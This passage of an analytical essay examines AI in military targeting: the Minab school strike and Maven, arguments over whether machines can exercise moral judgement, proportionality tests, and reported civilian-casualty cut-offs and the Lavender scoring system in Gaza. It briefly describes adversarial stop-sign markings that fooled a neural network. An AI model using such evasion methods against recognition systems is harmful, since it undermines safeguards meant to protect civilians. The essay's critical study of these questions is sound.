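Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. This is the central claim about AI in the case, and outsiders can't yet check it. "Recommended" might mean that the software picked out the building itself or that it moved an existing entry up a list, which would be different failures. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.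 His view is plausible and fits the reports about the coordinates, but it is the opinion of someone who has left the military.

The time pressure was probably worse in the weeks before the war than on the morning of the strike. The school was a fixed site and was hit about an hour into the campaign, so planners could have checked it well in advance. But the lists of potential targets reportedly grew by hundreds of locations in those weeks, which left analysts with far more to review. It was unclear whether the school was one of the new entries or had been on file since it was part of the base.

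### How one false entry gets past several checks

Suppose that planners reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The building at these coordinates is part of a Guard naval base.
2. Buildings on a Guard naval base are military objectives.
3. Few civilians are likely to be inside.
4. So the strike is lawful.

Only step 1 has to come from the outdated record, but step 3 depends on step 1. Anyone who thinks a building is a naval facility will expect to find sailors there, not several hundred pupils. The estimate of civilian deaths is therefore not a separate safeguard, because it will be wrong whenever the record is wrong about what the building is for. This is a reconstruction, since nobody has published the estimate for Minab, but it explains how one mistake can let a target pass the tests of both distinction and proportionality.

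Arkin's ethical governor would have had the same weakness, because a rule against attacking schools cannot protect a school that the system has labelled a naval building.

CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that officials had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The sources believed that this decision contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

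Critics worry about a machine that obeys its rules and kills the wrong people. If CNN's sources are right, Minab is a less clear example of this than it first appears. The strike went ahead because people set aside a check that it had failed, and a planner who followed the procedure exactly would have gone back to look at the building. To illustrate their worry, the critics would need a case in which the date of the record triggered no alert.

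### Fast software or old files

Some critics blame the strike on speed and misplaced trust in software. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On this view, a recommendation from a system like Maven looks finished, and the person who receives it has many more to review, so he approves it without asking how old the underlying information is.

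Others put more weight on old intelligence and a shortage of people to check it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, retells Bloomberg's investigation. It lists staffing cuts among the causes and describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as "gutted". The headline mentions only AI, but the article presents it as one of several causes.

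The evidence for outdated intelligence is better. The wall had gone up by 2016, before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, so the software didn't create the original error. Armies have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The databases meant to prevent such strikes did not have the embassy's current address.

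Maven may still have contributed to the error. Erfan says planners relied on the software for work that used to take human analysts hours. If analysts used to check a recent picture of each building, replacing that work removed the step most likely to reveal a playground. But if they mostly copied entries from the same database, they would have made the same error more slowly. The most important thing the Pentagon could disclose about AI's part in the strike is probably which of these is closer to the truth.

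Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). There is a reasonable case for using more AI here. Comparing thousands of old entries with new satellite images is dull work that people do badly when they are short of time, and software could repeat it every week. But if CNN's account is correct, people ignored earlier alerts and could ignore new ones too, so an alert would have to block the strike until a named person resolved it.

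### What the case can show about autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous system that took its targets from the same database would presumably have attacked the same school. Critics of delegation can fairly point out that it would also have removed any chance that a person might look at the image and object. But people had that chance at Minab and did not use it, so the strike is better evidence that human approval can be worthless than that removing it would make matters worse.

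A Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates hits whatever is there. An autonomous weapon might also examine the site with its own camera on arrival. In theory, it could then recognise a school and turn away, provided its designers had included schools among the things it looks for. It could also misread a courtyard somewhere else and attack a building that no planner had listed. The Minab strike did not test either possibility.

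One strike also can't give an error rate. To compare Maven with the older method, we would need to know how many wrong targets each proposed and how many of those were caught in time, but the targets that people rejected don't make the news.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the standard example of a person who refused to believe a machine. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite warning system when it reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then of four more. His job was to assess the warning and pass it up the chain of command, and he reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

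Petrov expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said that his chances of being right had been about even.

Petrov's story is not a very good proof that human intuition can do what no program can, though people sometimes use it as one. An engineer could write down each of his reasons and program a system to lower its confidence when an attack is implausibly small or when radar doesn't confirm it. More impressively, nobody had given Petrov that list. He drew on general knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which was not among the satellite system's inputs.

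The story is also famous because he turned out to be right. An officer with the same temperament might dismiss a real attack, and most people who trust a faulty system never become well known. By CNN's account, the people involved in the Minab strike went ahead while the software displayed the warning. The two cases give little support to a general rule that humans doubt and machines don't.

### What a machine would need in order to doubt its inputs

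For a machine, doubting an input means treating it as possibly false and acting differently as a result. The first half of this is fairly simple mathematics. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 per cent of the military buildings in a database become schools each year. The chance that an entry is still correct after ten years is then

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent.

Now a satellite image shows sports markings on the ground outside. Suppose such markings are visible at 60 per cent of schools and at 2 per cent of naval buildings. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a probability, the chance that the building is still military becomes

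(0.82 × 0.02) / (0.82 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent.

With these invented figures, the record's age creates moderate doubt, and one image then makes the building probably a school. But if the program stores "naval facility" as a plain fact, the probability starts at 100 per cent, and the same calculation leaves it there whatever the image shows. Any design that discards the level of certainty early on, as Arkin's governor does, has this problem.

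A machine would also need to track where its information came from. Suppose three databases list the building as military, and each has an 18 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.18³, or about 0.6 per cent. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 18 per cent. A system that combines many sources can count one old mistake several times and so assign a very high probability to a false record. It is unknown whether Maven did anything like this at Minab.

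A system must also consider possibilities that nobody listed, which is harder. The calculation above works because "school" was already one of the options. If the only options are "naval barracks" and "naval warehouse", sports markings will make barracks more likely, since sailors also play football. Petrov considered possibilities beyond those his system gave him. A modern AI model trained on a wide range of text and images could probably suggest "school" for this building without a prepared list, but designers would have to ask it for other explanations and give it recent images as well as the database entry.

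Finally, the doubt has to affect whether the strike goes ahead. At 13 per cent almost anyone would hold fire. At 82 per cent a cautious designer would have the system withhold the target until somebody had looked again. That delay does little harm when planners have had the building on file for years. It does more harm when hundreds of entries are equally old and the attack is due to start in a few days. A commander would then be tempted to lower the certainty that the system requires. With a lower threshold, the system would approve the targets without displaying a warning.

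## Lawful targets that a person would spare

A weapon can have accurate information, apply the law correctly and still kill someone whom most soldiers would spare. The best-known example comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

### The girl with two goats

Scharre tells the story in the introduction to *Army of None* (2018). In the spring of 2004, his sniper team climbed a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan to watch for Taliban fighters. There was little cover, and soon after dawn a farmer saw them. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, often glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats. They later realised it came from a radio she had been using to report their position.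 Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The team fought them off, but the noise brought out the whole village and the soldiers had to call to be evacuated.

When they discussed afterwards what they would do next time, nobody suggested shooting someone like her. Scharre told an audience at the Carnegie Council in May 2018 that they had considered catching the person and searching for a radio, to find out whether the enemy already knew about them.

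Scharre thinks that shooting the girl would have been legal but wrong. In the talk, he said that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her. In the book, he made the same claim about a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants. Only the book's claim follows from the legality of shooting her. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, so a weapon could comply and never shoot anyone. What it did to the girl would also depend on its orders. To target her, Arkin's ethical governor would have needed an obligation to attack enemy scouts. Given that obligation and no rule about children, it would have started searching for a weapon and a release point.

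### Whether the law allowed it

Scharre calls the girl a combatant, but Birhane (2021) explains in *Targeting of Children in Non-International Armed Conflicts* that combatant status does not exist in wars between a state and an armed group. The girl would have been a civilian, whom soldiers may attack only while she takes a direct part in the fighting. Reporting a team's position to fighters who are about to attack it probably causes harm directly enough to count as direct participation. The ICRC also requires that the act be designed to help one side against the other. It is less clear that a five-year-old's act meets this requirement, though whoever gave her the radio presumably had that purpose.

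The rules on direct participation in hostilities set no minimum age. Pack (2016), in *Targeting Child Soldiers*, surveyed international law and found that armies may target children who take part just as they may target adults. Birhane agrees that children can become lawful targets, but argues that there is legal support for applying the direct participation test to them differently.

Scharre is probably right about the law, but it permitted killing the girl only in narrow circumstances. She would have regained her protection once she stopped taking part, perhaps by the time she was walking home. The law also tells soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the team had not yet recognised the radio. They could see a child who kept looking at them. Scharre says she wasn't convincing as a goatherd, but that is weak grounds for killing someone.

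A weapon with only the soldiers' information might have held fire for purely legal reasons. One with a better microphone might have identified the radio at once, which would have removed the doubt that protected the girl. Better sensors, which people usually expect to make weapons safer for civilians, could in this case have made it lawful to kill a child.

### The naked soldier

Michael Walzer collected similar cases involving adult soldiers in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the First World War, the British officer Robert Graves saw through a telescopic sight that a German was taking a bath behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him. In the same war, the Italian officer Emilio Lussu couldn't bring himself to shoot an Austrian who had just lit a cigarette. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, didn't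 shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench and holding up his trousers.

Walzer accepted that killing these men would have broken no rule of war, since a soldier in the bath is still a soldier. Graves, Orwell and Lussu chose not to shoot because they briefly saw the enemy as an ordinary man.

Almost everyone agrees that shooting the girl would have been wrong, but the two British soldiers disagreed about shooting the man in the bath. Sparing him may have been generous rather than obligatory. If so, a machine that shot him would have done only what the sergeant did, and a critic has to explain why the loss of that generosity counts against the machine.

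Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even when ordered to. An autonomous weapon has some leeway in choosing which enemy to attack, but once it has chosen, it will carry out its programming. Sending it therefore removes the last chance to revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus thinks that pity or mercy can make it better not to kill someone whom one is permitted to kill, particularly as many combatants die only because they were in the wrong place. He doesn't claim that enemy combatants have a right to that last chance.

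One objection is that modern weapons have already removed most opportunities for pity. NATO's bomber pilots in the Kosovo war flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus replies that a pilot still had to decide whether to press the button. He also accepts that when a person has almost no power to intervene, existing weapons are more troubling than people commonly assume. This is consistent, but it means that his argument also applies to many non-autonomous weapons, such as artillery shells, which nobody can call back once they are fired.

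The difference may be how much time passes between the last human decision and the strike. A shell lands within a minute or so, while Scharre says the Harpy can search for radars for up to two and a half hours. If a similar weapon searched for people, its targets would have time to surrender, fall asleep or take a bath before it struck.

Designers could make a weapon abort some attacks. If it aborted one in ten at random, some enemy soldiers would survive, but nobody would call that mercy. Leveringhaus's argument depends on the claim that a weapon cannot refrain for a good reason its designers did not foresee. Even if this is true, he doesn't think it rules the weapons out. Since no combatant's rights are at stake, he thinks a large enough reduction in casualties could justify losing the ability to refrain for such reasons, and he asks defenders to show that the weapons would achieve that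 reduction.

### The argument that nobody can write moral judgement down

Whether a machine could refrain for an unforeseen reason depends partly on what moral judgement is. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. The anti-codifiability argument is one of the two they offer:

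1. A programmed machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce that judgement to a complete set of rules.
2. People cannot reduce it to a complete set of rules.
3. So a programmed machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

They also draw on a view from just war theory that those who fight must be capable of moral judgement, and conclude that armies should not replace soldiers with such machines.

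They spend most of their effort on premise 2. They rely on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979, following Aristotle, that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. In a passage quoted on Philosophical Disquisitions, McDowell wrote that even with a very subtle code, there would sooner or later be a case where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. The girl with the goats is such a case for the rule that soldiers may attack anyone who takes a direct part in hostilities.

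Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, goes further. He thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, because a fact that favours an act in one situation can count against it in another. For example, an enemy's inability to shoot back normally favours an attack, but the helplessness of the German in the bath was probably part of what put Graves off.

Premise 2 can rest on a less radical view. Many philosophers who believe in moral principles think that people need judgement to apply them. "Use no more force than necessary" is a good rule, but somebody has to judge how much force is necessary, and would also have to interpret any further rule about necessity.

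*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) argues that the laws of war raise a similar problem. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, contrasts computer commands with abstract rules. A command specifies an exact condition and action, so it leaves little to interpret. A rule such as "Treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them, and laws tend to fall between the two. Even a child can tell a parent's order from a rule in a game without being able to define the difference, but an engineer has to represent such differences explicitly in a model. Schieman considers this a hard research problem and leaves open whether engineers will solve it.

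Purves and colleagues base their claim about machines on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to follow a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the tacit, intuitive knowledge people use when they decide. Purves and colleagues don't settle what moral judgement requires instead. They suggest it might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, and they think all of these are beyond a programmed computer.

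### Adding a rule for children

An engineer who hears Scharre's story will probably want to add a rule against attacking children. A machine following that rule would have spared the girl, and writing the rule takes no moral insight.

Pack has proposed a similar rule for human soldiers, who could target children under 12 only in self-defence. The exception is needed because soldiers may have no other way to stop a six-year-old who is carrying a bomb towards a crowded checkpoint. But it also makes Scharre's case difficult again. The girl was unarmed, but her reports were bringing armed men to kill his team. Self-defence could justify shooting her if helping an attack counts as attacking. If it doesn't, soldiers would have to hold fire while a small child directed mortar shells at them. Separate rules for scouts and mortar spotters would not settle the case of a child who does both. The weapon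 would also have to tell an eleven-year-old from a thirteen-year-old, and an armed group that knew the rule would have a reason to recruit younger children.

So McDowell may well be right that the exceptions never end, but rules can still be useful, because each new exception might cover a rarer situation than the last. A weapon whose rules fail once in ten thousand cases could be better than the soldiers it replaces.

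Designers can also choose which mistakes to risk. A weapon that fired only at people who were shooting at someone would spare the girl, the man in the bath and the man with the cigarette, without understanding childhood or nakedness. Armies would dislike it because it would let many lawful targets go. Holding fire isn't always safer, since the fighters it spares may kill villagers an hour later. But its designers could avoid the particular wrongs in these stories without a complete account of morality.

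### Coding only the prohibitions

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon with an even simpler task. People choose its target as usual, but the weapon does not carry out the attack if it unexpectedly detects something it must not attack, such as a red cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender. Galliott and Scholz call this design "minimally just" and contrast it with Arkin's governor, a "maximally just" design that is meant to determine everything that is permissible, including what is proportionate. They think this more complicated reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors.

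Galliott and Scholz have in mind accidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train is crossing. The strike on the Minab school makes their idea more attractive, though much depends on how the weapon identifies what is protected. They suggest programming in the locations of schools and hospitals as well as using image recognition. Image recognition might still help if the list were as out of date as the Minab records.

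One objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their vehicles. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, and that checking suspicious markings with the Red Cross would help expose fakes. They add that the weapon responds only to protected objects that planners did not expect. But if planners have seen a genuine red cross and dismissed it as a trick, the weapon presumably won't prevent the attack.

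Enemies might also fool the image recognition. In one experiment, researchers put marks that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team tested a system that finds the sign in the picture before classifying it, and that system recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging but say the question needs more research.

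The proposal avoids the anti-codifiability argument because a person has already used moral judgement to choose the target, so the weapon doesn't need any. But the weapon would not have spared the girl if somebody had aimed it at her, since a child with two goats is not a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender. The proposal would be a sensible addition to weapons that people aim, but it does not support letting a weapon choose whom to kill.

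### Learning without written rules

Danaher's objection about machine learning targets premise 1, since a machine that learns from examples needs no written principles. He also mentioned a more speculative possibility, a computer that emulates a human brain. Its instructions would describe how neurons behave and need not include anything about right and wrong.

These examples show that "codify" is ambiguous. It can mean listing principles that a person could read and follow, and McDowell and Dancy give reasons to think that nobody can do this for morality. It can also mean finding any procedure that a computer could run to reach the same judgements, even if it consisted of billions of numbers that nobody could interpret. Premise 1 is plausible only in the broader sense, but the arguments for premise 2 support it only in the narrower one.

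To repair the argument, Purves and colleagues would have to show that human brains do something that no computation can reproduce. Some philosophers of mind believe this, but it does not follow from moral rules having exceptions. Dreyfus's point about lists of instructions applies much better to older, rule-based programs than to trained networks.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that a weapon that learns still acts within a framework set by its programmers, even when its behaviour is several layers of learning away from them. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for what the weapon does, but a weaker reason to deny that it could have judgement, because soldiers also learn within frameworks set by parents, schools and armies.

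Bellaby also argues that a machine with real autonomy could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which would make it too unpredictable for military use. But Graves's reluctance was also a kind of disagreement with what the army expected of him. A weapon capable of such disagreement might satisfy some of the critics, but that capability is also why commanders would not want it.

Learning also has a disadvantage compared with written rules, because people may not know what the machine has learned. Leveringhaus imagines a robot that learns to treat children in general as threats after one child throws a rock at it. A system trained on the decisions of soldiers like Scharre might learn to spare people with goats instead of children. Tests of the kind that researchers now run on language models can catch some of these mistakes, but only if the testers think to include cases that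 distinguish the two, such as a child without goats.

### An objection to every possible machine

Purves and colleagues conceded that their premises might be false, but said that if they were right, their claims would apply to all future machines and "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality". They meant that their argument, unlike complaints about poor sensors, does not depend on the current state of technology.

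That is correct, but it is no reason to believe the premises. A mathematical conjecture is also necessarily true if it is true at all, and mathematicians still want a proof. Danaher found the claim about codifiability somewhat plausible but wouldn't bet his life on it.

The reply also makes the argument more fragile in one respect. An objection based on error rates weakens gradually as machines improve, but this one would fail completely if a single machine exercised moral judgement. Purves and colleagues concede that such a machine is barely possible.

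They also have to explain what would be wrong with a machine that lacked moral judgement but attacked the wrong people less often than soldiers do. They answer with their second objection, that those who kill in war must act for the right reasons. This objection doesn't depend on whether anyone can write morality down.

### Discretion and cruelty

The freedom that let Orwell hold his fire also lets soldiers kill people whom the rules protect. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. Leveringhaus mentions the case to show that states can pay compensation even when a soldier acts outside the chain of command. It also shows what can happen when a soldier is able to depart from his orders, because a machine that could only carry out its programming would not have left the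 base unless somebody had sent it.

Schieman observes that soldiers who break the laws of war can nearly always understand what those laws require. He considers this ability morally important even when they make no good use of it, but it does not seem to have helped the people in the villages near Bales's base.

Armies could try to allow mercy without allowing cruelty by tolerating a soldier who declines to shoot a lawful target and punishing one who shoots an unlawful target. They could likewise let a weapon hold fire on a lawful target but never fire on an unlawful one, as Arkin did with his governor. This would be better than unlimited discretion, but it would not make mercy fair. Orwell wrote that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a "fellow creature", and soldiers may find that easier to see in people who look or pray as they do. The German in the bath was safe from one British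 soldier and not from the next, although his own conduct had not changed.

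## Weighing civilian deaths against military gain

Graves and Orwell each had to decide whether to shoot a single enemy soldier. In a town, an attack on a lawful target will often kill his relatives or neighbours too, and the attacker has to decide whether killing him justifies their deaths. This judgement is probably the hardest part of the laws of war to turn into a calculation.

### A comparison with no exchange rate

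The proportionality rule appears in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty provides no common measure for comparing the harm with the advantage.

*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (Zając 2023) is the most detailed attempt to apply this test to autonomous weapons. Zając notes that military advantage can consist only of ground gained or enemy forces weakened, and that its size depends on the commander's plans. A single tank may not matter much, but it matters a great deal if it blocks the road that next week's offensive will use. If the commander picks another road, the tank stops mattering.

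The test also depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected before the attack, so a strike that kills far more people than predicted isn't unlawful for that reason alone.

Even perfect information wouldn't settle how to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Zając imagines an attack that will certainly kill three enemy soldiers and two civilians, with no other military effect. He thinks this might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting but usually not elsewhere, though he doubts it would break the law anywhere. He also discusses a real American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. The captain fired missiles at a building, knowing a mother and child were inside, after trying other ways to drive the occupants out.

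The philosopher Thomas Hurka has proposed that in such cases a nation should weigh the lives of its own soldiers and those of enemy civilians roughly equally. On that view, the captain's choice was acceptable if his two men would otherwise have died, but it would have been wrong if six civilians had been in the building. Hurka's rule can't be applied to most attacks, because few save a known number of soldiers. Someone who bombs a supply depot, for example, cannot say how many lives that will save.

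Since the law forbids only excessive harm, doubtful cases tend to favor the attacker. The statute of the International Criminal Court is even more lenient, because it makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". The legal philosopher Adil Haque would instead have soldiers hold fire unless an attack is clearly proportionate. A programmer could implement either rule, but somebody would first have to choose between them.

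### The parts that software can estimate

Zając follows the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso in dividing the test into three steps. Somebody estimates the civilian harm, somebody assesses the military advantage, and somebody decides whether the harm is excessive. Different people can take these steps, and Zając argues that software can take the first, known as collateral damage estimation, because it is "physics, not ethics". In its simplest form the estimate is a multiplication:

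expected civilian deaths = civilians present × chance that each one dies

The second factor depends on the size of the warhead, the strength of the walls and the weapon's accuracy, all of which engineers can test. Software can also compare ways of attacking. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, gives the example of a building with a neighbour on one side and open ground on the other, where the direction of the attack determines whether the neighbour is in the blast area.

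The number of civilians present is much harder to estimate, because people move and nobody can measure it on a test range. An attack can also kill people outside the blast. If bombing a bridge wrecks the power station beside it, people may die because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając thinks planners must count these deaths, and suggests storing the locations of such installations in the weapon's memory beforehand.

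None of this defines what is excessive. One proposed aid rates both the civilian harm and the military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and assigns a verdict to each of the nine combinations. Zając objects that people then have to argue about what "moderate" means. He makes the same objection to Arkin's table of military necessity, and he is right about both.

### Bugsplat and the casualty cut-off value

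Armies have to act anyway, and some have used numbers to decide. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US planners used software that predicted the damage from a particular weapon arriving from a particular direction. It drew the damage on a map as an irregular blot, like an insect on a windscreen, and planners nicknamed it "bugsplat". If the blot touched a block of flats, planners could try a smaller bomb or a different angle.

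Military planners combined predictions of civilian deaths with a cut-off above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden. In the 2003 air campaign, any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians went to the Secretary of Defense. According to press reports that year, commanders submitted more than fifty such strikes and the Secretary approved them all, so the cut-off apparently didn't stop any of them.

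A strike below the cut-off can still be disproportionate. Killing 29 people to destroy an empty lorry would satisfy a limit of 30 but plainly break the law. Officers who use the cut-off properly apply it in addition to the legal test. When they treat every strike below the number as acceptable, the cut-off becomes a moral calculus in its own right.

### The thresholds reported in Gaza

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza suggest that some officers did this. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) describes a decision-support system of that name, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. By this account, the army knew that about 10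 per cent of the markings were errors, and it often bombed the marked men at home at night, when they were easiest to find and their families were with them.

The Lavender software scores every person in Gaza from 1 to 100. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that it starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everybody else's data resembles theirs. Somebody then picks a cutoff score, and everyone above it becomes a target. Lowering the cutoff adds targets who resemble known militants less.

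The army set the limit on bystander deaths separately. Two of Abraham's sources, in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, said that the army decided early in the war to permit up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked. It had previously authorised none for targets of that rank. It several times authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander.

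The army disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, The Conversation reported. According to another article in the AI Incident Database, the army denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said that it does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive (Fortune, 2024). That statement is compatible with the reported thresholds, since an army that permits 15 deaths for a junior fighter presumably does not consider 15 excessive.

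Later reporting has done more to support the reported thresholds than to settle what Lavender is. In December 2024 the New York Times published findings from interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives, and that the high command occasionally approved strikes that risked as many as 100. In November 2023 the army halved the limit for low-level targets. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, but maintained that its methods were lawful.

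In a Washington Post investigation from the same month, republished by the NZ Herald, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, said that the acceptable figure in 2014 was one civilian death for a high-level target. The Post's sources also described Lavender as a scoring system, which is hard to reconcile with "simply a database". Their account of the checks was more mixed than Abraham's. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a related system took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender score but cut this to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers skipped confirmation.

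The Post reported that one soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the case could go to a commander. The formula did not account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children too young to have one. The soldier was stunned by how crude it was. The army said generally that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

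Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and the news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. But the figures for junior targets are similar, and the army has confirmed that the rules changed. The film *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 soldiers, including some who calculated how many people a strike on each house would probably kill. "Naza" is the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. The directors conclude from the testimony that the killing of civilians was intentional.

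The Jerusalem Post replies that calculating collateral damage does not show that anyone targeted civilians. Commanders must make this calculation to obey the law, and Abraham's own 2024 report described it as a condition for bombing. The newspaper says the real dispute is about which limits the army set, how reliable its estimates were and what happened when an estimate came near the limit. This describes the dispute over the numbers fairly, though the army still has much to explain.

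### One strike under several limits

In a hypothetical case, a junior fighter is in a block of flats where 160 other people live. Planners give the strike a 70 per cent chance of killing him. Phone data suggest that a quarter of the residents are at home, and engineers estimate that each person inside has a 30 per cent chance of dying.

160 × 0.25 = 40 civilians present

40 × 0.3 = 12 expected civilian deaths

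The cut-off is 15, so the strike can go ahead. But suppose half the people inside are children without phones, and nobody has corrected for this. Then 80 civilians are present and the expected number of deaths is 24, well over the limit, although the fighter, the bomb and the military advantage are unchanged. The strike exceeds the limit once the estimate of people present passes 50, so a fairly small error in the phone count can determine whether it is allowed.

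The chance of killing the fighter did not affect either verdict. At a 0.7 chance, the planners are accepting about 17 civilian deaths for each such fighter they can expect to kill (12 ÷ 0.7). At 0.1, they would be accepting 120, and the strike would still pass. If one marked man in ten is not a militant, as Lavender's reported error rate suggests, the chance that this strike kills a real one falls to 0.63, and the figure rises to about 19. The cut-off does not account for this unless somebody adjusts it for the chance of success.

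An expected value of 12 can also describe different risks. If each of the 40 people has a separate 30 per cent chance of dying, the toll will probably be near 12, with roughly a one in nine chance that it exceeds 15. If instead the whole building has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing and killing everyone, the toll will be either zero or 40. Some commanders would accept the first risk but refuse the second, even though the expected toll is the same.

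The choice of cut-off matters at least as much as the estimate. Here is the same strike under limits like those reported from Gaza:

| Permitted civilian deaths | Verdict with 40 civilians present (12 expected deaths) | Verdict with 80 present (24 expected deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (junior targets before the war) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 10 (after the army halved the limit of 20) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
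| 15 or 20 (junior targets early in the war) | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 100 (senior commanders, on a few occasions) | Permitted | Permitted |

The arithmetic is the same in every row. Whoever set the limit at 15 civilian deaths rather than 10 had already decided that killing a junior fighter could justify killing 12 of his neighbours, perhaps weeks before anyone knew who he was or where he lived. On the day of the strike, an analyst estimates the deaths, a program compares the estimate with the limit, and an officer confirms the result. Every step can be correct without anyone asking whether killing this man justifies those deaths. If it doesn't, the decision is only superficially correct, because the rule was too coarse.

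The limit may have risen because Israeli commanders thought, after 7 October, that disabling Hamas quickly was far more valuable than it had been in 2014. The law ties permissible civilian harm to military advantage, so that might justify a higher number. It doesn't obviously justify a single number for every junior fighter, since killing one man at home in bed rarely changes a battle.

### Zając's case for setting values in advance

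Zając agrees that software well below human intelligence cannot judge when civilian deaths are excessive. But he thinks people can often make that judgement for a weapon before they send it, and he describes three ways to do so.

Zając's simplest proposal is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians to harm, which he says covers almost all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting in deserts and jungles. Another is for a commander to choose a specific target and set a limit on how much civilian harm its destruction would justify. The weapon then estimates the harm when it arrives and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. Zając sees no moral difference between this and giving a pilot the same limit. Unlike the software, a pilot might even lower the estimate out of a strong desire for the mission to succeed.

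His boldest suggestion is a "price tag" for a whole class of military hardware. Every few days, commanders would answer questions such as "How many lives is a tank worth" in a given sector. The weapon would then search that sector and attack the tanks it found, as long as the expected harm stayed below the limit they had set. That limit would reflect only the advantage of destroying almost any tank. Since the weapon couldn't recognise when a particular tank was especially important, it would hold fire in some cases where a soldier would shoot.

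Zając answers people who find this inhuman by pointing out that health authorities drew up formulas for distributing Covid vaccines, and few would have preferred to leave the choice to each local doctor's intuition. The comparison is only partly apt, because a vaccine formula distributes a benefit among people the authorities are supposed to serve, while a formula for strikes sets how many bystanders an army is willing to kill to destroy a tank, and those bystanders have no say in it.

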